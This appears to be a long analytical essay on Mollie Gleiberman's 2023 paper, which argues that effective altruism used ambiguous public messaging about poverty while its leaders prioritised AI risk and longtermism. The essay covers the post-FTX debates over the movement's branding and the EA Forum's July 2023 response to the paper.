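# How effective altruists responded to Mollie Gleiberman's paper on strategic ambiguity

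## What Gleiberman's paper says about effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible, and the movement built around it. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) argued that the movement had presented itself to the public as a campaign against global poverty while its leaders and most committed members cared mainly about artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future. Gleiberman was a PhD student at the University of Antwerp, whose Institute of Development Policy published the paper in April 2023. Five months earlier, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, had collapsed. A few effective altruists responded to the paper in July 2023 on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site.

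### The movement and its organisations

The movement's official introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, gives five examples of its work: preventing pandemics, providing basic medical supplies in poor countries, AI alignment research (which tries to ensure that very capable AI systems further human values), ending factory farming, and improving the decisions of governments and other institutions. The movement became known for its medical work. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries will often spend over a million dollars to save one.

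Much of the work on AI rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007. That year Toby Ord, a philosophy student at Oxford, announced Giving What We Can on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. He relaunched it in 2009 with another student, William MacAskill (then William Crouch), and its members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers service, in 2011. The two Oxford groups were registered as a single organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), "for flexibility and efficiency", as one of the people involved recalls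 in *Why I give*. CEA runs the EA Forum and the main conferences, and supports student groups. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), grew out of GiveWell and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

Gleiberman's history also includes two older centres of work on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

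### How Gleiberman worked

Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's online writing without taking part in it. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, most dating from 2006 to 2022. Of those she analysed, 849 came from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, and 106 from a third forum, Felicifia. The rest included blogs, organisations' web pages, tax forms, grant announcements and student-group handbooks. She looked for recurring themes, used web archives to recover earlier and deleted versions of pages, and traced grants from funders to recipients. Two anonymous reviewers read the paper, which she drew from a longer study in progress.

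Gleiberman did not interview anyone. CEA publishes guidance on how members should talk about effective altruism and advises them to consult it before giving interviews, so she expected answers "far less candid" than the discussions that were already public. She did write to organisations to check facts. In October 2022 she asked CEA whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. CEA asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying. She got the title deeds from the land registry.

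A public archive like this is good evidence of what particular people told one another, and when. If someone advises colleagues to lead with one cause and keep another for later, the advice shows an intention. The archive is much weaker evidence of how many people shared that intention, because Gleiberman favoured posts by leaders and prominent members, along with posts about outreach, and does not count how many of the 4,836 texts express the views she quotes. A difference between two texts also does not prove that anyone planned it. An author who wrote about malaria nets in a newspaper and about extinction on a forum may have been tailoring the message to each audience, or may have cared about both causes.

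### One vocabulary for two audiences

Gleiberman sorts the movement's writing by audience. What she calls public-facing EA appears in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, and centres on giving to proven charities for the global poor. Core EA reflects the aims of leaders and highly engaged members, who discuss them mainly among themselves, and it centres on AI safety and existential risk. She traces the core agenda to the transhumanists of the early 2000s, who wanted to use technology to enhance humans and overcome death. She regards "longtermism" as a new label for that agenda.

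The same phrases serve both audiences. Gleiberman borrows the term "glittering generalities" from Lee and Lee's 1939 study of propaganda, where it means words that listeners approve of without examining what the speaker intends by them. "Doing good" is her main example. Somebody who has just heard about malaria will take it to mean helping the sick, and a speaker who means research on AI has said nothing false. This is the strategic ambiguity of her title. She sets out the double meanings in a long table, part of which comes to this:

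| Phrase | Meaning in public-facing EA | Meaning in core EA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value calculations from subjective starting probabilities |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI and biotechnology, technological stagnation |
| The most effective charities | Those GiveWell recommends | AI safety groups and technology-policy institutes |

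Gleiberman illustrates the mechanism in detail with the term "impartiality". The public version comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their shoes. A child dying of malaria overseas matters just as much, and an aid organisation can reach that child, so distance is no excuse for keeping the money. In this version, impartiality means ignoring where people live, and the practical conclusion is to donate to a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

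In core EA, the distance is in time, and people matter equally regardless of when they live. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, and they cannot vote or speak for themselves. If an action lowers the chance of extinction even slightly, its expected benefit (the change in probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake) can exceed anything a malaria charity offers. A donor who accepted the first argument because all people count equally now hears that the same principle favours AI research.

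Unlike the first argument, the second assumes that people who may never exist have a claim comparable to a sick child's, and that somebody today can predictably improve their prospects. Gleiberman complains that the familiar word keeps listeners from noticing such extra assumptions. A longtermist can reply that one principle may have several consequences, and that working out the less obvious ones is ordinary philosophy. The current official introduction groups developing countries, animals and future generations under impartiality, so a newcomer now meets all these readings at once.

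Ambiguity also provides what Gleiberman calls plausible deniability. If critics object that the movement has abandoned the poor, its defenders can answer that poverty was only an example and that they had promised to do the most good. Such cases are hard to judge. An early introductory page, *What is effective altruism?*, lists giving to fight poverty, career advice and animal welfare among CEA's activities, then calls them "just our current best guesses". On Gleiberman's reading, that phrase leaves the movement free to drop these causes later, but it also gave readers fair warning that the causes might change.

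### The funnel

Gleiberman also describes the shared vocabulary as a "credibility bridge". In her account, recruits agree to something modest, such as giving effectively, then move in small steps to more radical conclusions, hearing the same words at every stage. She thinks recruits who make this move are "being indoctrinated into a belief system" and learn little that is new.

Gleiberman relies on the funnel model for the organisational side of this. In this model, outreach attracts people with widely accepted causes and leads some of them to less familiar ones. The term comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The funnel model*, its staff compare their work to a sales funnel, in which many people hear of a product and fewer buy it. Gleiberman lists the levels, from "audience" through "followers", "participants" and "contributors" to "core" and "leadership". Agarwalla and Khandelwal,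 two community builders who later wrote about the model's limits, quote the model's definition of core members as people who "have devoted most of their resources to acting on those ideas".

Gleiberman claims more than the original document supports. The document assigns no cause to any level, and it says emphatically that members at every stage should understand effective altruism as accurately as possible. In the companion piece, *The Concentric Circles model*, CEA explains that the levels reflect how engaged a person is, and mentions separate communities around AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare. CEA also told its mailing list about the models in the *CEA update, May 2018* (2018), which suggests it was not trying to keep them secret.

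Gleiberman bases the link between levels and causes chiefly on the movement's 2017 survey. The survey's analysts reported that newcomers typically arrive through poverty relief and take up other causes later, and they placed poverty at the top of the "outreach funnel" and AI towards the bottom. This shows that the progression is common, but not whether anyone planned it.

The other outreach documents she cites show the organisations changing course. After several years of popular books and press coverage, Kerry Vaughan of CEA argued in 2017 that mass media garbled the movement's ideas, and that conversations with fewer people would preserve them better. CEA drew the same lesson in *Models of Community Building*. By 2018 it was concentrating on turning contributors into core members, and in 2021 Todd wrote that recruitment of newcomers would have to grow again or the supply of engaged people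 would run out. A 2019 guide for local groups described poverty and animal welfare as easier subjects to begin with, but warned that people who heard only about those might later feel they had been subjected to a "bait and switch". Gleiberman takes such advice as a sign that the organisations knew about the problem, but it could equally show that some were trying to correct it.

### The evidence of intent

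Gleiberman's best evidence is remarks by members of the movement, the earliest of which comes close to a stated plan. In 2011 a high-school student complained on the Felicifia forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours talked only about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right. The leader wrote that public messaging should focus on lives saved, that "hardcore members" could hear about x-risk, and that resources could go to reducing it if an excellent opportunity appeared. Gleiberman withholds the writer's name but notes that other founders who posted on the forum never disputed the writer's claim to a leading role.

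MacAskill's 2012 remark is milder. He wrote that new effective altruists tend to begin with global poverty or animal suffering, then hear the case for reducing existential risk and "often are convinced" by it. He plainly knew that people changed causes this way and approved of it. But he was describing persuasion by argument, and nothing in the sentence implies that anyone hid the interest in existential risk from newcomers.

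Yudkowsky was blunter, arguing in 2015 that x-risk could not be the public face of effective altruism because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI risk charities, agreed that year that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, asked about his fundraising organisation Raising for Effective Giving, said that it prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". His answer is useful because it distinguishes the organisation's top priority from what it asked donors to support and explains the difference, though it does not show that money raised for the poor went anywhere else.

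Gleiberman also uses biographical evidence. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to make the group's first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010, was writing about existential risk while newspapers presented him as a donor to poor people abroad. These cases make it very hard to maintain that the Oxford founders discovered existential risk late. They are weaker evidence about GiveWell, because neither Karnofsky nor Hassenfeld appears in her list of early enthusiasts, and she dates Open Philanthropy's choice of AI safety as a priority to 2016.

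Some of the strongest evidence comes from members who disliked the practice. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, urged effective altruists in 2017 to name the cause they really thought best, and complained that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who ran summer programmes for gifted teenagers, compared the arrangement, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church. Others had no complaint, such as a Forum user called Jeremy, who took several years to come round to longtermism but "never felt duped". The practice therefore had both influential defenders and open critics. Gleiberman's phrase "a deliberate strategy" describes the defenders well, but the quotations don't support applying it to the movement as a whole.

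### What she claims and what she grants

Gleiberman describes the movement's interest in AI as "hidden in plain sight" rather than secret, because the material was on public forums and websites where journalists and academics seldom looked. She dates leaders' more open endorsement of AI work to about 2016 or 2017, when 80,000 Hours began to rank AI and existential risk at the top of its list of world problems. She therefore sees the apparent turn to longtermism after MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* as a change in communication, because the movement had held these aims from the start.

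Gleiberman describes the result as an identity crisis. A movement once famous for frugality was paying for retreats, personal assistants and, by her count, more than $44 million of property, while some members defended gifts to poverty charities partly for the sake of the movement's reputation. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, wrote in 2021 that his main reason for not wanting EA to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. In her conclusion, Gleiberman also argues that academics who criticise the movement's reliance on randomised trials are discussing Singer's ideas about giving rather than the movement as it exists.

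Gleiberman has "no doubt" that all effective altruists believe they are doing good. This concession weakens her charge less than it might seem to, because someone can honestly think AI is the most important problem in the world and, for that very reason, think it right to talk to strangers about malaria. She objects to a lack of candour in how effective altruism is presented. In her conclusions she goes further, writing that founders and core leaders considered poverty relief "merely a first step in converting new recruits". A few of her quotations come close to supporting this, but the careers of the Oxford founders do not establish it, because someone can work on both causes and value both.

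Gleiberman anticipates the objection that many members really do work on poverty. She describes "grassroots" effective altruists, who know the movement through its public material, take it to be a loose network for effective giving, and often donate generously on that understanding. She also acknowledges that some deeply involved members know the movement prioritizes AI and still choose present-day causes. Neither group changes her conclusion, because she equates the movement's aims with those of its founders, its most engaged members and its funders.

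In a 2019 survey reported in 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism in a nutshell*, 22% of people involved in effective altruism thought global poverty should be a top priority, compared with 11% for risks from AI. By headcount, the public picture of effective altruism was not far wrong. Gleiberman could reasonably answer that control of money and organisations matters more than headcount, but she itemises particular grants and houses and doesn't break down the movement's spending by cause. GiveWell's donors alone have now given more than $2 billion to the charities it recommends.

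## The argument over branding after the collapse of FTX

Effective altruists had been arguing for more than a year about how to present their movement when Gleiberman's paper reached the EA Forum in July 2023. Several participants raised complaints similar to hers, but none were responding to her. They disagreed about whether to keep one name for all the causes, build separate fields with their own names, or keep the one name and state priorities more openly.

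### The case for a big tent

A "big tent" policy keeps several causes and degrees of commitment under the name "effective altruism". In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, defended it in *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* (Freeman, 2022). MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, and Freeman expected a wave of newcomers who would wonder, among other things, whether effective altruists had "an ulterior agenda". He wanted the movement to appear united by the question of how to do the most good rather than devoted to a particular set of conclusions. He thought this would attract a larger group, though one that would be harder to organise.

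Most of Freeman's advice concerned "shop fronts", the organisations, local groups and conferences where newcomers arrive. Giving What We Can was trying to offer first-time donors easy choices, such as helping people now or helping future generations. Freeman also described a new member who left a conference "discouraged and embarrassed", feeling that the movement had no place for someone with a modest income and no plan to change careers. But he advised members to develop subfields without branding them as effective altruism.

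Thomas Kwa, who had organised groups at two universities, objected partly on grounds of honesty. He argued that praising low-impact acts, such as giving blood, to attract people misrepresents what members think of those acts. He added that the movement looks elitist largely because it does elitist things, such as recruiting at top universities and getting more than 80% of its funding from billionaires. Freeman replied that he wanted to show the diversity the movement already had, and that he would not call something "EA" if it wasn't. Kwa said this cleared up a lot. But Gleiberman's complaint is about the movement's leaders and funders, and a newcomer could not learn which causes they put first from even an accurate picture of members' views.

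Philosophers have used the term more loosely. Amy Berg, in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, imagines Anne, who supports reproductive rights because of her own experiences and looks for the charities that best advance them. Big-tent effective altruism in Berg's sense includes Anne, even though she did not choose her cause by asking what does the most good overall. Freeman's version is narrower, since he wanted that question to unite the members.

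Outsiders had also noticed the concern with presentation. A September 2022 article in Salon argued that longtermists had adopted the weaker of two definitions of their view because it put fewer people off. On that definition, the long-run future is one important priority among others.

### What FTX changed

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, funded longtermist projects through a grant programme called the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay. In November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy after customers rushed to withdraw their money and it could not pay them. MacAskill resigned from the fund. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried, and "self-hatred for falling for this deception", if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

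The fraud at FTX made effective altruists less willing to take their leaders' word, though it is no evidence about whether the movement is candid about AI. Some of their questions were about image. A Forum post that month, *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), pointed out that the movement had presented Bankman-Fried as frugal when he was not, and asked whether 80,000 Hours knew this when its podcast held him up as an example. It also asked why the Future Fund had left some grants undisclosed and how leaders decided which members would speak to the media.

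In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a critique of more than 20,000 words called *Doing EA Better*. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed. Part of the critique resembles Gleiberman's argument about double meanings. Members praise one another as "value-aligned", which sounds like a shared wish to do good, but the critics thought it usually meant accepting a set of views that included longtermism and utilitarianism. They said they had witnessed most of what they described, and they gave little evidence that an outsider could check. But they were insiders, and they objected to the vocabulary several months before Gleiberman published.

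Leaders also had legal reasons to say less. *Media attention on EA again* warned members in November 2022 that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill later explained that Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, followed its lawyers' view but could not share their advice with him. These legal concerns explain some of the silence about FTX, but they have no bearing on how an organisation describes the causes it works on.

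### Savoie's proposal for a transparent scope

CEA held *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023), a push for public debate about the movement's direction, from 12 to 24 June. One of the better-received contributions was *EA organizations should have a transparent scope* (Savoie, 2023), published on 14 June. Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, asked organisations to state publicly which causes and activities they cover, especially over the next twelve months.

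Savoie mainly worried about gaps. If an organisation appears to cover an area, others leave it and funders give less, even when nobody is doing the work. Two groups with broad mandates can also unknowingly do the same job. People feel misled when an organisation "misportrays itself", and some drop out when they approach what looks like the main organisation for their interest and find that it does something else. Savoie did not accuse anyone of concealing a preferred cause, and an organisation could cause all these harms through vagueness alone.

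His remedy was a short template, which he filled in for Charity Entrepreneurship. It gives:

- the organisation's top three goals for the year, the first being to start about ten charities
- three activities that take more staff time than outsiders would expect, and three that take less
- budget items that are larger or smaller than people would expect, with amounts
- a chart of how resources divide among causes in practice

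An organisation does not have to justify any of this. Savoie had found that some organisations hesitated to publish a scope that might change, but he thought rough numbers were much better than none.

One commenter said that a public-facing organisation such as Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has competitors and must sell itself, so a prominent list of what it does not do could weaken its pitch. The commenter suggested putting the details on the EA Forum. Another agreed that this was the least an organisation could do, but thought effective altruists should be clear even if it meant underselling themselves. Posting on the Forum would serve Savoie's purpose fairly well, because the people deciding whether a gap needs filling read it. It would do little for a donor who sees only the website, and disclosure to insiders alone is close to what Gleiberman means by "hidden in plain sight".

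Another commenter suspected that CEA was the main target and defended it. CEA already said on its website that it ran the Forum, supported local groups and held conferences, and it linked to a list of areas it was not focusing on. The commenter argued that more detail would take staff away from better work, and that some people will never look however much an organisation publishes. A critic answered that the list dated from March 2021 and that there was no recent public budget. CEA's chief of staff explained that the site's front page ranked high in searches for "effective altruism", so CEA aimed it at newcomers to the movement rather than people curious about CEA. CEA later published its 2023 budget.

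One exchange concerned 80,000 Hours. A commenter had gathered from one of its posts that only about 20% of its effort went to anything outside existential risk and "EA meta", meaning work on the movement itself. Another was startled, because they had been sending people interested in public health there for advice. A third pointed to the organisation's ranking of world problems. The information was public, but a Forum user who recommended the organisation to others had missed it.

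### Separate fields or one movement

Claire Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded the growth of the longtermist community. In a July 2022 memo, which she published the following June, she argued that recruiters who care most about existential risk should talk about it. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, asked such readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and then learning that new technology might soon cause a catastrophe. She thought they would try to convince people of the danger directly. They would probably not begin with the philosophy of doing good, because many capable people find it too abstract and can fear for their families without it.

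Most of Zabel's reasons concern effectiveness, but two concern candour. She thought people who arrive through effective altruism are sometimes surprised and disappointed because what looked like an accessible way to be a good person turns out to be partly elitist and far from its roots. She also wrote that "it feels a bit dicey to me to intro people to EA first" when recruiters expect them to end up somewhere more specific. Zabel funded much of the recruiting, and her concern is very close to Gleiberman's objection to the funnel. But she did not think the reasoning itself was deceptive, and she wanted to keep the older route open while moving a medium-sized share of effort away from it for a few years.

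She conceded that a surprisingly large fraction of people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. A commenter writing as OllieBase objected that if the movement had settled on a simple pitch for effective charities in the early 2010s and stopped explaining its principles, it might have taken much longer to reach existential risk. Jelle Donders made a similar point about the future, arguing that effective altruists will work on existential risk for as long as it looks most important, but that people recruited only for existential risk may not move on when another problem looks more important.

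In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Arden Koehler (2023) of 80,000 Hours favoured a modest shift towards particular fields but rejected several common reasons for a larger one. She was not convinced that FTX had badly damaged public opinion of effective altruism, and she guessed that a field devoted to preventing pandemics would attract reckless, ambitious people about as readily as effective altruism did. She gave more weight to the claims that AI safety had become easier to promote on its own, that a catastrophe might come soon, and that effective altruists had good reason to be surer of their priorities than before.

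Koehler also quoted colleagues who thought the single label confused people. Karnofsky had written that it put very different projects under a wrapper that seemed self-righteous and "punchable". Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours worried that trouble in one cause would spread to the others. Koehler replied that comparing causes openly does provoke criticism, but makes the movement more interesting and "more transparent". Zabel had claimed greater transparency for the opposite policy, but the two meant different things by it. Newcomers can learn from a label like "existential risk" which cause recruiters hope they will take up, and from "effective altruism" how the recruiters chose it, so either label alone gives an incomplete account.

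MacAskill argued in the comments that the choice depended on when transformative AI would arrive. He thought a movement devoted to AI safety looked better if it was less than ten years away, whereas effective altruism would have time to recruit and adapt its priorities to a changing world if it was more than thirty years away. Ben West of CEA doubted this, because a world close to transformative AI might change so fast that adaptable people would matter more.

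### The working group

Leaders had also been discussing the question in private. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited six people to join a group on whether outreach should move from effective altruism to particular causes. They were Zabel and James Snowden of Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Bowerman, and MacAskill. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy staffed the group, which met twice and then filled in an anonymous survey. Stern (2023) reported on the survey in *Update on cause area focus working group* on 10 August, some weeks after the Forum had discussed Gleiberman's paper.

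The members nearly all wanted more outreach for particular causes and proportionally less for effective altruism. On a scale where 5 meant keeping the current balance and 10 meant moving entirely to causes, most answers fell between 6 and 8, with one at 3. Everyone wanted CEA to replace one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI, at least as an experiment, and nobody wanted to abandon the term "effective altruism". They put the damage from FTX at 4.5 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant "moderate". Other proposals divided them:

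| Proposal or claim | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much EA outreach understates its x-risk motive in a problematic way | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism or x-risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy should start a separate programme for effective altruism as a principle | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| CEA should run only cause-specific conferences | 3 | 0 | 5 |
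| CEA should take "EA" out of the Forum's name | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The first row, which matters most for Gleiberman's argument, shows that six of eight people at or near the top of the movement's main institutions thought a significant fraction of its outreach played down existential risk to a problematic degree. This is better evidence of what leaders believed in 2023 than remarks from old forum threads. It supports her description of the outreach but does not show whether anyone played down the risk on purpose. Stern had also told respondents to give off-the-cuff guesses, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

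The split over 80,000 Hours alarmed one commenter, who thought that after FTX it should be "self-evidently good" for organisations to be as transparent as possible about their motivations. A survey respondent replied that the question was in effect whether 80,000 Hours should be more transparent than it already was, and that they had answered probably not because the published ranking made its views fairly clear.

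The web director of 80,000 Hours, who had not been in the group, gave a longer defence. The director said that the ranking, one of the site's most popular pages, explained why existential risks came first, and that they seldom met readers who had misunderstood this. They argued that opening with existential risk might even mislead people, because 80,000 Hours had chosen it because of an argument and could change its mind. But the director agreed that the front page, the introductory essay and the opening of the career guide contained little about existential risk, and later reported adding text to all three and to the "about us" page. The additions suggest that the commenter was at least partly right, and they evidently took little effort.

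Other readers objected to the group's membership. It included nobody from animal welfare, and several members were current or former trustees or senior executives of Effective Ventures, which the Charity Commission was then investigating. Another reader asked whether "cause-specific" outreach simply meant AI safety. There is some basis for this suspicion, since the field-building plans in Stern's account are all longtermist.

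### What each option costs

Keeping one brand lets people change causes without leaving their friends and colleagues, and gives obscure problems attention they might not get elsewhere. Koehler valued both benefits. But newcomers cannot tell from the name what a group will ask of them, and some members' causes interfere with one another. Zabel gave the example of people who want to talk freely about whether insects are sentient sharing a label with people who need to look respectable to the American government.

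With separate brands, a donor to a malaria charity doesn't need an opinion about AI, and an engineer worried about AI doesn't need to hear about giving away a tenth of their income. But separate brands also weaken the pressure to ask whether a whole field is worthwhile. Commenting on Koehler's post, jackva observed that a single-cause organisation can hardly announce that its cause has become less important, because its fundraising depends on saying the opposite. An organiser from EA NYC feared that funders would dismantle local groups that had taken years to build. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, warned that replacing "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risk" would neglect longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes. New names can also be evasive. Somebody who works on pandemics mainly for the sake of people in the distant future leaves out their main reason if they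 tell recruits only that a pandemic might kill them.

Keeping one brand and adding disclosure preserves the shared movement and needs no reorganisation. The disclosure statement takes some staff time, goes out of date, and works only if it appears where newcomers will see it. It can also force organisations to admit things they would rather not. Kaleem (2023), in *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, asked CEA and Open Philanthropy to say whether they were trying to spread effective altruism everywhere or to win over a small number of influential people. Kaleem suspected they had already chosen the influential few and were reluctant to say so because it would tell most of the world that it had no part in the decisions that mattered most.

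## The EA Forum discussion of July 2023

Jeroen De Ryck posted a link to Gleiberman's paper on the EA Forum on the evening of 17 July 2023, about three months after the paper came out. His post included a summary of the paper's argument.

De Ryck was a sympathetic member with some doubts. In other Forum comments, he wrote that he was a geography undergraduate and had thought of starting an effective altruism group at his university. The collapse of FTX and then Nick Bostrom's public apology for an email had made him hesitate, because he did not want to represent a community "about apologizing for other people's actions". He also thought that newcomers faced a high bar, and that the movement's ideas beyond its basic principles were "weird" and hard for many people to grasp.

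When archived, the linkpost had 81 points and 10 comments. Points are votes in favour minus votes against, with established users' votes counting for more. Of the fifty posts that appeared on the Forum between 14 and 17 July, only two had more points, and three had more comments. Savoie's post on transparent scope, a month earlier, reached 193 points and 21 comments. So a fair number of people thought the paper worth reading, though they didn't necessarily agree with it, and few commented. Archived copies of five of the comments, without the writers' names, contain four different replies to Gleiberman.

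### Whether the critique came too late

One commenter said the critique "feels like 5 years too late". They accepted that many effective altruists had once been less upfront about longtermism, but thought there had since been a sustained effort to change this. They said anyone who had taken the introductory course would know how much longtermism mattered to the movement. They had read only the summary, and asked whether anyone thought parts of the critique still held.

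The first commenter conceded that many members were less than open before about 2018, and disputed only whether the problem had lasted. A second commenter pointed out that Gleiberman largely agrees about the timing, quoting her conclusion, where she describes the movement's apparent turn to AI as a change in communication, "to more openly present the movement's core aims". She dates more open endorsement by leaders to 2016 or 2017, slightly earlier than the first commenter did.

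The best evidence for the first commenter's view comes from a Forum discussion in mid-2022, a year before the linkpost, in which members complained that the movement's organisations promoted longtermism too heavily. One member had gone through the introductory materials and found that, from late 2017 to early 2021, the movement's main website had at least three articles on AI or other longtermist causes, one on animal welfare and none on global poverty. AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes in the second edition of the *EA Handbook*. Another member counted five sections on causes in the eight-week introductory course for students, three of them on longtermism, and found no criticism of longtermism in the course. Somebody who looked up effective altruism in 2019 would therefore very likely have come across AI.

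A member of CEA's staff, apparently Max Dalton, replied that some of these choices had been mistakes and apologised for the ones he had made himself. He said most of them dated from 2017 and 2018 and that CEA's work had changed since. He often regretted the label, saying CEA could reasonably have done the same things under a name that didn't imply representing the whole movement. The Forum now marks the comment as no longer endorsed by its author.

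But a course or a website reaches people who seek it out, not someone who read a column about malaria in 2014, set up a monthly donation and never visited the Forum. Leaders knew that this older impression of effective altruism persisted. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill, who wrote in 2019 that CEA understood effective altruism quite differently from much of the general public, and Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who said in 2020 that people thought it was only about donating to proven programmes for the poor. Both were trying to correct the mistake, which supports the commenter's claim of a sustained effort, but that effort had limited success. When *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, journalists were still calling longtermism a "recent outgrowth" of the movement, or a breakaway sect.

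Journalists are partly to blame for that, since 80,000 Hours had published its ranking of world problems years before. Still, MacAskill had become known through a TEDx talk, a televised-style debate series and regular articles in the magazine Quartz, mostly about giving to the poor, and a correction made in a student course would reach far fewer people. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of leaders also seems to weaken the commenter's case, since most of them thought a lot of outreach still played down existential risk too much.

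A third commenter replied to the request for parts of the critique that still applied, writing "I think it holds up" and saying that similar concerns had led them to write a highly upvoted post about transparent scope a month earlier. The commenter was almost certainly Joey Savoie, who uses the name Joey on the Forum and wrote a post that fits the description and date. He was the most senior person known to have sided with Gleiberman in the thread, and as co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship he dealt with many of the organisations concerned.

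It is less clear how much of the paper he was endorsing, because a person could share his post's worry about vague organisations and still reject Gleiberman's history entirely. His comment is good evidence that a well-placed insider thought organisations were still describing themselves badly in 2023, but it is not evidence of whether they did so on purpose.

### Whether priorities changed or only the message

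A commenter also objected to the passage from Gleiberman's conclusion, finding it interesting but remembering a different order of events: the movement had shifted towards AI, its public image had caught up after a delay, and the movement had then shifted further. If this is right, the public image was once accurate and became outdated without anyone needing to conceal anything.

Gleiberman's evidence on this point is mostly early writing by people who later became influential. Carl Shulman, whom she counts among the movement's leading thinkers, set out an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that she considers almost identical to today's longtermism. Jason Matheny, who introduced Toby Ord to the health statistics used for comparing charities, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. Rob Wiblin, CEA's executive director from 2013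 to 2015, had been blogging about the risks of AI since 2009. Nick Beckstead won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute with part of his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which he finished in 2013.

Anyone who thinks priorities really changed has to explain these writings. The July commenter didn't try to. Participants in an earlier Forum thread about when effective altruism started had discussed the problem in 2022 or early 2023, though they were not replying to Gleiberman.

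One of them thought the usual story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" was mostly wrong, or at least that the change was more partial and gradual than people supposed. They listed four strands of the movement: helping people alive today, mostly in poor countries; animal welfare; the long-term future; and "meta" work on the movement itself. All four had been major themes at the first EA Summit in 2013 and, as far as the writer could remember, for a few years before that.

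Somebody replied that "MacAskill was definitely a longtermist in 2012", but that they didn't think he had mentioned longtermism in *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 book, or in other introductory material. They thought people spoke of a pivot because the communication had changed, as 80,000 Hours became explicitly longtermist and most introductory material followed. This is very nearly Gleiberman's conclusion, reached from inside the movement. The commenter compared the critics' view to a "sharp left turn", an AI alignment term for when a system becomes much more capable and stops behaving as its designers expected. In the critics' view, longtermist values had been there all along but mattered less while the movement was weak.

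Others in the thread doubted that there had been a strategy. One described a movement that began without a fixed cause, argued at length about which was best, and gradually settled on longtermist ones. As evidence, they quoted Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who wrote in 2012 that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a "relatively high-potential cause" and that GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, would write more about it. Another participant suggested that many people had always believed future generations mattered, but only later came to think that there were practical ways to help them and that the problem was important enough to try. The participant admitted that this might just be their own story, which they dated to 2011, 2018 and 2022.

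This is the most convincing answer anyone gave to the early documents, though it predates the dispute. Suppose a student in 2011 thinks that human extinction would be the worst thing imaginable, but knows of no organisation that can do much about it. She gives to a malaria charity and advises her friends to do the same. By 2018 research groups are working on AI safety, and she changes her mind about where to give. Her old forum posts about extinction would look to a historian like evidence of a concealed agenda, but her advice to her friends was honest both times.

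The explanation fits Karnofsky well, since he published his interest in catastrophic risk when it was still one of several candidates. It fits poorly with Matheny, who already thought in 2006 that donations could reduce existential risk cheaply, and it can't explain why the Giving What We Can leader advised in 2011 keeping existential risk for "hardcore members".

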